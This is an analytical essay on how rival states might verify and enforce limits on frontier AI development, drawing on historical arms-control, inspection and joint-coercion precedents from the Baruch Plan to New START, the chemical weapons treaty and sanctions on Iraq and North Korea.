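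According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The plan would eventually need verified restraint from China. But Amodei also wrote that pacing need not end the United States' lead, so China would be slowing down while behind.

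China's government replied within two days. Its foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. The phrase "Cold War script" in Stan's headline sums up the official response. The commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", treating one executive's essay as though it were government policy. Chinese researchers made a better argument in the Global Times, a state newspaper. Xiang Ligang said that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to contain it, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

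Amodei may be right about the danger despite Anthropic's commercial interest, but Xiang's objection is hard to answer. A penalty encourages a state to change its behaviour only if the penalty will end when the behaviour does. China could not get the chips back by adopting strict safety rules, because the aim is to keep it behind regardless of its rules. In the earlier example, the twenty states that stopped selling chips to State X promised to resume when it gave way. Without that promise, denying a state chips may give the states that do so more time, but it does not enforce any rule. In principle, the United States could turn denial into enforcement by offering China chips in return for verified limits.

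Two months later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls with a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to Xinhua (2026) in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*. The rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that chips might reach China illegally through them. China's foreign ministry called this "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

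Smuggling also weakens denial. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The target state can also retaliate. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports a threat of countermeasures if Washington persists. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals, and the resulting shortage of magnets shut a Ford factory in Chicago for a week.

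| | MIRI's draft treaty | Mutual threat | Chip denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | Inspectors and national intelligence services | Each rival's spies | The US government |
| Who declares a breach | The United States and China together | Each rival for itself | Nobody, since China has accepted no rule |
| Who imposes the penalty | Members jointly, or one member alone | Any rival that is able to | The United States and states that join it |
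| Who else bears the cost | States that lose trade or risk war | Anyone a wider war would reach | Chip sellers, buyers in third countries, firms hit by retaliation |

### What punishment costs the punishers

A penalty must harm its target, but the states imposing it must also be willing to bear the harm it does to them. An example, again with invented numbers, shows why nuclear weapons change this calculation.

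Suppose a forbidden training run adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a missile strike has a 50% chance of stopping it. The strike then removes 2.5 points of risk. If the target is a nuclear power and the strike has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe, the strike increases the total risk. If the target has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, and the chance of such a war is only 0.1%, the same strike looks worthwhile. Governments on both sides can work this out in advance, so the threat would deter a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, but not China or the United States.

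Different numbers can reverse the result. If the run added 20 points, a strike on the nuclear power would remove 10 points and add 3. Even in the first case, a cyberattack with only a 30% chance of success might be worthwhile if it was very unlikely to start a war. The possibility of such an attack is the best argument for the lower steps of MAIM. But the punishers would have to agree on the size of the risk, and while experts disagree about it, some governments will find a reason to hold back.

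Sanctions are safer than military force, but the states that impose them pay for a benefit that everyone shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves but did not send troops. European households paid far more for gas, India and China bought Russian oil at a discount, and Russia went on fighting. China's economy is several times larger than Russia's and supplies far more of what other countries' factories need, so sanctions on China would cost the states imposing them more.

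States can still impose some penalties without risking war. The injured state can resume its own training. This may deter a state that hoped to get ahead by cheating, as the earlier game showed, but it also restarts the race. Treaty members can also shut the violator out of shared safety research, or refuse to let its companies sell AI services in their countries. A sales ban could hurt a firm that needs foreign customers, but probably not a secret military project.

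The most promising penalties would be those the parties set up beforehand. Scher and colleagues mention several that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. New chips could also require regular approval from several states to keep working.

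With chips of that last kind, any one state could impose the penalty by withholding its approval, whereas an ordinary veto lets a state block one. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar device, under which sanctions would return unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a state could also withhold approval out of malice or to win an unrelated dispute. Governments would probably accept such locks only on chips they could do without, which would limit how much the penalty could hurt.

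## Have rival powers accepted inspection of themselves?

Governments have sometimes let a rival inspect even weapons they considered vital. Between 1988 and 2020, American inspectors visited Soviet and later Russian missile sites, and their counterparts visited American ones, with only one gap of about fourteen months. The two powers met two of the four tests by agreeing on a purpose and opening their territory. But none of the treaties behind these visits let a third party rule that either country had broken it. The United States had proposed giving a third party that power in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

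### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials for making atomic weapons worldwide. As the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts, the plan relied more on ownership than on inspection. It left out penalties so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties.

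Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), explains why an international authority's ownership of dangerous plants would help inspectors. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors who found a government running one would not have to work out what it was for. MIRI's draft AI treaty applies similar logic to unapproved training runs.

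Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", because he thought there would be little time to argue. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the controls were working. On paper the plan met all four tests, and it is hard to think of another great power that has offered so much when it alone had the weapon.

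Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and then discuss controls. Either order left one side exposed. Baruch's plan would have the Soviet Union open its uranium mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have the United States destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union, a closed country, was building its own. In a telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called inspection "the basic issue" and accused Gromyko of obscuring it.

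The Soviet position then softened, at least in public. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. By 30 December Gromyko was willing to let inspectors take some decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment, which Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the only major point of disagreement. The UN's atomic energy commission adopted its report that day, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

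Archival evidence suggests that the clause about the veto did not sink the plan by itself. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin did not expect Truman to give it up either. The Americans were hardly more flexible. According to the Department of Energy, they never considered concessions on the overall proposal, and they wanted to keep their bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe until adequate controls existed.

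Even so, the Soviet objection to who would judge violations was reasonable. Abolishing the veto would in principle have exposed the United States to punishment too, but most members of the United Nations were then closer to Washington than to Moscow, so the Soviet Union expected decisions to go against it. China or the United States could raise the same objection to an AI tribunal, depending on who appointed its members.

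### Missile factories

When the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles, in 1972, they relied on satellites and kept each other's inspectors out. They agreed to let inspectors in under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These Soviet missiles threatened Western Europe, and the American ones in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union, which had more, destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

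The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), as published by the Arms Control Association, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. The treaty also covered the garages that housed the Soviet Union's permitted mobile missiles. For up to three years, American officials could ask for the garage roofs at a base to be opened within six hours and kept open for observation by satellite.

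The hardest problem was in the closed Soviet city of Votkinsk, where American inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory. The factory no longer made the banned SS-20, but it still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains how the inspectors told the two missiles apart without entering the plant. The SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's, so they weighed and measured departing railway cars and took X-ray-like images of their contents. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and look into its open canister.

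In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile. They had much less to find out there than the Americans did at Votkinsk, because the United States assembled no missile that could be confused with a banned one. The negotiators included Magna for reciprocity, and its inclusion probably made the American presence at Votkinsk easier for Soviet officials to defend at home.

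The treaty had no judge to settle disputes. Either side could call a meeting of a Special Verification Commission to discuss a complaint, and either could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that its "supreme interests" were at risk. This worked while both wanted the treaty. The right to inspect ended on schedule in May 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials later said they thought Russia had fired the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a weapon meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher.

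Russia first denied that the missile existed and later denied that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. The commission met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, more than three years after its first accusation. A judge could hardly have ruled on so little public evidence. An accusation about a secret AI training run would probably also rest on espionage, and the accuser would be just as reluctant to reveal its sources.

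The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019. President Trump had cited Russian cheating and also China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. Russian officials had complained since the mid-2000s that neighbours such as China could build missiles the treaty barred Russia from having. Extending the inspections might not have saved the treaty, since Russia made the disputed missile far from Votkinsk, where American inspectors had monitored the factory gate.

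### New START

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could make eighteen inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, ten of these were short-notice visits to a working base, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could not check every missile, but a government that put extra warheads on some could not know which missiles the inspectors would choose.

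Both sides made full use of these rights. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) counts 328 inspections, almost exactly the maximum allowed in the nine years before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. The two governments also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their forces. The inspections and notifications continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and while the two governments accused each other of breaking the INF Treaty.

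The inspections never resumed. When the United States asked to restart them in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, while promising to respect the treaty's limits on numbers of weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but had no court in which to challenge it, so it withheld its own data and notifications. It described these steps as reversible to give Russia a reason to return to the treaty, but Russia did not.

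Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the two powers settled earlier disputes under START I, the predecessor of New START, through diplomacy and a joint commission that decided by consensus. Such a commission can clear up a misunderstanding, but it cannot make a government accept inspections it no longer wants.

American intelligence could follow the Russian arsenal fairly closely even without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that US officials found no large breach of the limits after the suspension, although they thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

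New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year and Trump called this a good idea, but Washington never formally replied. Russia says it will respect the limits as long as the United States does. Washington wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. China says the United States and Russia must make cuts first. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future, and one of its authors has proposed using satellites with the cooperation of the country being observed.

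On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out, though Xi Jinping did not repeat the demand that the others cut first. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), called state consent a principle of "paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. Putin remarked that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The passage on consent and courts is a poor sign for anyone who wants the three governments to accept a judge they cannot block, although it was not about AI.

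### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer than the missile treaties to passing the judge test. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it. International inspectors monitored the destruction of declared stockpiles, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. No member has a veto in the organisation that runs the convention, so its members could penalise Syria over Russia's objections.

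Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Neither the United States nor China could therefore block an inspection alone, whereas either could under MIRI's AI treaty. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors see.

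No state has ever used this right. Inspectors may have to wait four and a half days after landing before they enter the site, which may be long enough to remove the evidence. If they find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim to have proved its innocence. The accuser may also provoke a challenge in return. The United States weakened the right further with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

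In March 2018 somebody used a Russian-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. At Britain's request, the organisation's experts identified the chemical, but Britain did not ask for a challenge inspection in Russia. Less than six months earlier, the organisation had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The inspectors had checked this properly, but they could not detect anything Russia had left out of its declaration by doing so.

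The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose but no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up a secret weapons programme under an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. As Wasil and colleagues note, defectors exposed the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

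Because of that history, many governments concluded that the convention needed inspectors. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that visits would not catch violators and would expose company secrets and its own defences against biological attack.

The American argument had some force, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a government can destroy its stock before a visit and grow more afterwards. But inspectors can learn a lot from equipment that makes no sense for civilian work. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and denied everything, but the visitors saw chambers for testing explosives and left convinced that the programme was offensive.

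Later visits broke down over reciprocity. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open non-military biological sites to one another, and Russian teams visited drug company sites in the West. Russia then wanted access to military laboratories to be mutual and negotiated separately, but the three countries never agreed on terms. Western officials still do not know everything that happened in the Russian military laboratories.

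Inspecting AI looks more like inspecting biological weapons than chemical ones. A trained model is as easy to hide as a vial of bacteria, whereas a chemical arsenal takes up warehouses. Drug companies' opposition helped defeat the proposed inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI companies would have at least as much to protect.

### Smallpox

Rivals have achieved more when neither had to trust the other with its security. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The United States supplied money and experts, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

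Local officials sometimes vaccinated people against their will, but nobody coerced either superpower. Each contributed what it chose and could have stopped at any time. The campaign was solidarist cooperation based on consent, and it succeeded partly because a country that contributed less than its share gained no military advantage over one that contributed more.

According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, the Soviet military was meanwhile producing smallpox as a weapon. The end of routine vaccination made that weapon more dangerous. The health officials who worked with Henderson were sincere as far as anyone knows, and probably did not know about the weapons program. A joint project on AI safety could likewise produce useful research while each government learned little about the other's secret work.

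The smallpox eradication campaign left a small example of inspection. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus, and the World Health Organization sends teams to check their safety, which means looking for leaks at two known sites. The organization's member states have repeatedly postponed destroying the remaining virus.

### What made inspection acceptable

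Missile inspections lasted longest because inspectors could count the missiles, both sides had to admit inspectors, and either side could withdraw from the agreement. The table compares these conditions across technologies. The AI column and the time estimates are inferences, and the time estimates are rough.

| | Missiles | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
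| What inspectors can count | Missiles, launchers, warheads | Shells and tonnes of agent | Very little, since a small sample can grow into a stockpile | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Civilian use of the same equipment | Mostly space launch | Much of the chemical industry | Vaccines, brewing, research | Nearly all commercial AI |
| Time to rearm after leaving | Years, if the missiles are gone | Months | Weeks or months | Days, if the chips are still in place |

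Chips meet the counting condition for now, as long as dangerous training needs thousands of them. But while destroying a missile removes a weapon that takes years to replace, dismantling a data centre doesn't remove the models it has already trained, because copies of them may be anywhere.

Inspection could be formally reciprocal, since the United States and China both have data centres to open to inspectors. Whether it would seem fair depends on the kind of limit. The INF Treaty took both sides to zero, so the Soviet Union's larger arsenal didn't give it a lasting advantage. A freeze on AI at current levels would preserve any American lead, and China could object to it much as the Soviet Union objected to Baruch's timetable. A single ceiling for both countries would be closer to the INF Treaty, but only if it also restricted existing AI models above it. The leading country would then have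 to give up more, as the Soviet Union did in 1987.

The right to leave makes a treaty easier to sign and less dangerous to obey, because a government knows that it can respond if the other side cheats. When a state left a missile treaty, the other side also had time to react. Sixteen days after withdrawing from the INF Treaty, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, but it did not deploy a new launcher system of that kind abroad until 2024. A state that left an AI treaty with its chips intact could resume training almost at once. MIRI proposes requiring a state to disarm before it leaves. A less drastic rule might keep surplus chips in storage under the other side's seals. A state could take them back, but everyone would see it do so, and installing the chips would take weeks.

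The missile treaties also depended on keeping arms control separate from other disputes. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this separation has ended. Russia tied New START to the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. AI agreements would be even harder to keep separate, because the United States uses chip exports as a tool in its wider rivalry with China and most of the best chips come from Taiwan.

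Negotiation also takes time. The INF talks began in 1981 and took six years, including more than a year when the Soviet Union had walked out. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, as estimated earlier, the compute needed for a particular AI capability would fall about 47,000-fold in that time. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on how a limit can be changed, and by whom, before spending years negotiating the number.

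## Have rival powers jointly coerced other states?

Rival powers might find it easier to agree on limits for other countries than for themselves. If the United States and China both feared a training run in a third country, they could cut off its chip supply, freeze its money abroad or, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. Great powers have jointly tried to coerce other states since the defeat of Napoleon, with mixed results.

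### The Concert of Europe

In November 1815 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia renewed the alliance that had beaten Napoleon, and three years later they admitted France to their meetings. Historians call their habit of consulting one another the Concert of Europe. The five powers agreed to defend the borders drawn up at the Congress of Vienna but disagreed about whether to protect the governments inside them.

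In July 1820 army officers and members of a secret society forced the king of Naples to accept a constitution. The emperors of Austria and Russia and the crown prince of Prussia met that autumn at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia. In November their ministers signed a protocol that would let the alliance expel any state whose government had changed by means the allies considered illegal, and use force to restore the old order. Britain and France had sent only observers, who learned of the protocol after the signing. When the British envoy complained, the three powers withdrew their signatures and called the document a draft.

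The British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, had rejected this kind of enforcement six months earlier, after a revolution in Spain. He wrote in a cabinet paper of 5 May 1820 (*Castlereagh's State Paper of 1820*) that the allies had united to free Europe from French conquest and had never meant to form "an Union for the Government of the World". Britain would act when "actual Danger" threatened Europe, but not on "abstract and speculative Principles of Precaution".

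Castlereagh answered the protocol itself in a despatch of 16 December, which appears in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Troppau Prot 7*. He assumed that the great powers would have the new right against one another as well as against Naples. Each would then have to admit foreign troops whenever the state sending them thought it necessary. No British minister could advise the king to accept this, because the law barred foreign troops from the country without Parliament's consent. Castlereagh doubted that the other monarchies would like it any better. He was applying something close to the fourth test almost 150 years before Bull wrote his essay.

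Castlereagh also cared about who would do the enforcing. The German states had accepted a similar power over one another, but their common assembly directed its use and their joint forces enforced its decisions. Under the protocol, the strongest states would decide for themselves. In English School terms, this is the difference between solidarist enforcement and great power management, though this reading of Castlereagh is an inference. He predicted that other states might form counter-alliances and fear of invasion could make moderate revolutions more violent.

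Castlereagh believed that any state could intervene when upheaval in another country seriously endangered it, and that no treaty could define such cases in advance. He accepted that the upheaval in Naples might endanger Austria in this way, since Austria ruled much of northern Italy. He asked only that Austria explain its intentions to the allies and leave Europe's borders alone. In January 1821 he told British missions abroad about Britain's disagreement with its allies, in a letter printed in Hansard as *Circular Despatch to His Majesty's Missions at Foreign Courts*, but insisted that the alliance was still cordial. Two months later an Austrian army entered Naples and restored the king's absolute power.

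Castlereagh's principles therefore give only limited support to pluralists who want to protect State X. They would allow a neighbour in serious and immediate danger to attack the data centre on its own judgement, provided it told the other powers first. He objected to turning such exceptions into a general law, partly because later rulers might use that law less kindly than the ones who wrote it.

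The powers soon disagreed about which rebels to suppress. France invaded Spain in 1823 to restore the Spanish king's absolute power. The three eastern monarchies approved, but Britain had advised against it. In 1827 British, French and Russian ships destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino, which helped the Greek rebels and dismayed Austria. When a revolution in Paris overthrew Charles X in July 1830, the eastern monarchies recognised his successor instead of invading. The Troppau principle plainly covered this revolution, but acting on it would have meant war with a great power.

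### Britain and the slave trade

In February 1815 the powers meeting at Vienna condemned the Atlantic slave trade as contrary to humanity, but set no date for ending it and no penalty for continuing it. Britain, which had banned its own trade in 1807, tried to enforce abolition by signing treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands from 1817 that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships for slaves.

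Courts with judges from both countries decided what to do with a captured ship. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would settle the case. The accused ship's government might win the draw but could not block a verdict, so these courts came closer to passing the judge test than any of the missile treaties. The courts freed almost 80,000 people. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez considers the treaties, and the international and national courts that enforced them, central to ending the slave trade.

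The treaties covered only ships of the countries that signed them. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, released a French slave ship because Britain had no right to search foreign vessels in peacetime. Many captains avoided the treaties by changing flags. An average of 525,000 enslaved people still crossed the Atlantic in each decade between 1811 and 1850, according to Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). A company facing strict AI rules could similarly move its training to a country outside the agreement.

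France and the United States had their own navies and suspected Britain of using the patrols to control the seas. France accepted mutual searches in 1831, but French anger over the boarding of merchant ships caused a diplomatic crisis in 1841. France refused to ratify a wider treaty it had signed with the other four great powers, and in 1845 Britain had to suspend the existing arrangement. Kaufmann and Pape think the quarrel pushed Britain towards an understanding with Russia that later helped cause the Crimean War. The United States banned the import of slaves in 1808 but did almost nothing about slavers using its flag until 1862. By then, Abraham Lincoln's government was fighting the slave states and needed British goodwill.

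Britain used force against weaker countries. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and bring them before British courts, without Portugal's permission. Portugal signed a stricter treaty three years later. Parliament passed a similar law against Brazil in 1845, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships there. Brazil then began to enforce its own ban, and the number of enslaved people arriving fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to fewer than 1,000 in 1852. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about four-fifths of the Atlantic slave trade, and attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions.

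An estimated 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and the campaign cost an estimated 1.8% of national income each year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national product in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. The naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest came from lost business and higher sugar prices. Not trading in slaves was therefore about 35 times as expensive as stopping others from doing so. The total depends on how British trade would have grown without abolition, which nobody can know precisely, but the gap between the two costs is too wide for this uncertainty to matter much. A government that limited its own AI companies while policing everyone else's might also find that limiting its own cost more.

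Britain had reasons to accept the expense that another country might lack. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the abolitionists were mainly trying to reform a society they considered corrupt, and that they several times held the decisive votes in domestic politics. Britain also had the world's strongest navy. The campaign shows that one determined power can enforce a rule that others endorse only in words, although this may take sixty years. It is not an example of rivals enforcing a rule together.

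### An approach to Moscow

In 1963 the United States asked the Soviet Union to help stop China from building a nuclear bomb. This is the closest historical case to two AI powers acting against a third country's project, though the comparison is an inference. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) gives the best account, based on declassified American documents.

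President Kennedy believed that a nuclear-armed China would threaten the American position in Asia. The Sino-Soviet alliance was breaking up, and he hoped Moscow would share his fear. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff listed possible measures, from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade, air attacks and the use of a small nuclear weapon. They called open force unrealistic because it might lead to a wider war and could not guarantee that China would keep to a test ban. They thought Soviet support would make air attacks much less likely to escalate. A Pentagon official then wrote a paper that ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

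On 15 July Kennedy cabled Averell Harriman, his envoy negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, and asked him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested. He played down the split with China and said that countries became more restrained once they had the bomb, since those without it shouted loudest. He would not isolate China over the test ban while France was also refusing to sign.

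Burr and Richelson add that it would have been politically impossible for Khrushchev to discuss attacking a fellow communist state, a reason he could not easily give an American. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and some of his colleagues already disliked the quarrel with China. Harriman meanwhile wrote in a telegram, described in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, that he suspected Khrushchev wanted the test ban in order to isolate China. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev was prepared to put diplomatic pressure on China but not to use force.

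The United States might have offered Khrushchev something in return for his help against China. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had complained in May about a proposed NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a say in nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the plan, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it. Joint coercion of China would thus have required a bargain over Germany too, which the Americans never offered.

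Historians disagree about how seriously to take Kennedy's idea. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later called the discussions "talk, not serious planning or real intent", and Lawrence Freedman thinks Kennedy had nothing specific in mind. But documents show that officials did make plans. After Khrushchev's refusal, the Pentagon asked for a plan for conventional air attacks, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down.

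Other officials began to question whether the danger justified an attack. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a nuclear China would probably be cautious and would not change the balance of power in Asia. He added in a memorandum that an attack might miss some facilities and that China could rebuild the others (summarised in Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Bundy approached Dobrynin again ten days later, but the ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on 16 October.

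The planner's doubts about the targets were well founded. American analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium and thought there was a reactor at Baotou. China had built a uranium-processing plant there, and its first bomb used enriched uranium. An attack on Baotou might have delayed the programme, but the attackers would have misunderstood their target. States planning to stop an AI project could make a worse mistake, since outsiders can learn even less about a data centre.

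In 1969 the positions were reversed. During fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Moscow asked foreign governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By October China's leaders had left Beijing. The United States did not encourage an attack, and in 1972 President Nixon visited China, which had become useful to Washington against Moscow.

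### Iraq

After the Cold War, the Security Council's permanent members began to jointly coerce other states. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed a trade embargo within four days. In November it authorised force, with China abstaining, and an American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army early the next year.

Resolution 687 of April 1991 then required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The embargo would stay in place until it did. Inspectors could demand access anywhere in the country, and Iraq had no vote on whether it had complied. In Iraq's case, the arrangement met all four tests. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the permanent members had not accepted similar inspections themselves.

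The disarmament of Iraq was more successful than most outsiders realised at the time. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq could not prove this because it had kept poor records and obstructed inspectors. A government that secretly deleted a forbidden AI model would have the same difficulty proving it had done so.

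The Council's unity lasted about seven years. In October 1997, when the Council threatened to restrict the travel of Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections, France, Russia and China abstained. Iraq owed money to France and Russia and was offering their companies oil contracts. The embargo had also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, which troubled governments with no commercial interest in Iraq. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, had said in March that disarmament alone would not be enough to end the sanctions. This gave Iraq less reason to disarm and the other powers reason to think that the United States really wanted a new Iraqi government.

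In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days without a new vote. Russia recalled its ambassadors from both countries. A few weeks later, newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The inspectors did not return for almost four years.

### North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions five days later. China voted for them even though a treaty bound it to defend North Korea. Over the next eleven years, the Council tightened the sanctions after further nuclear and missile tests. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year.

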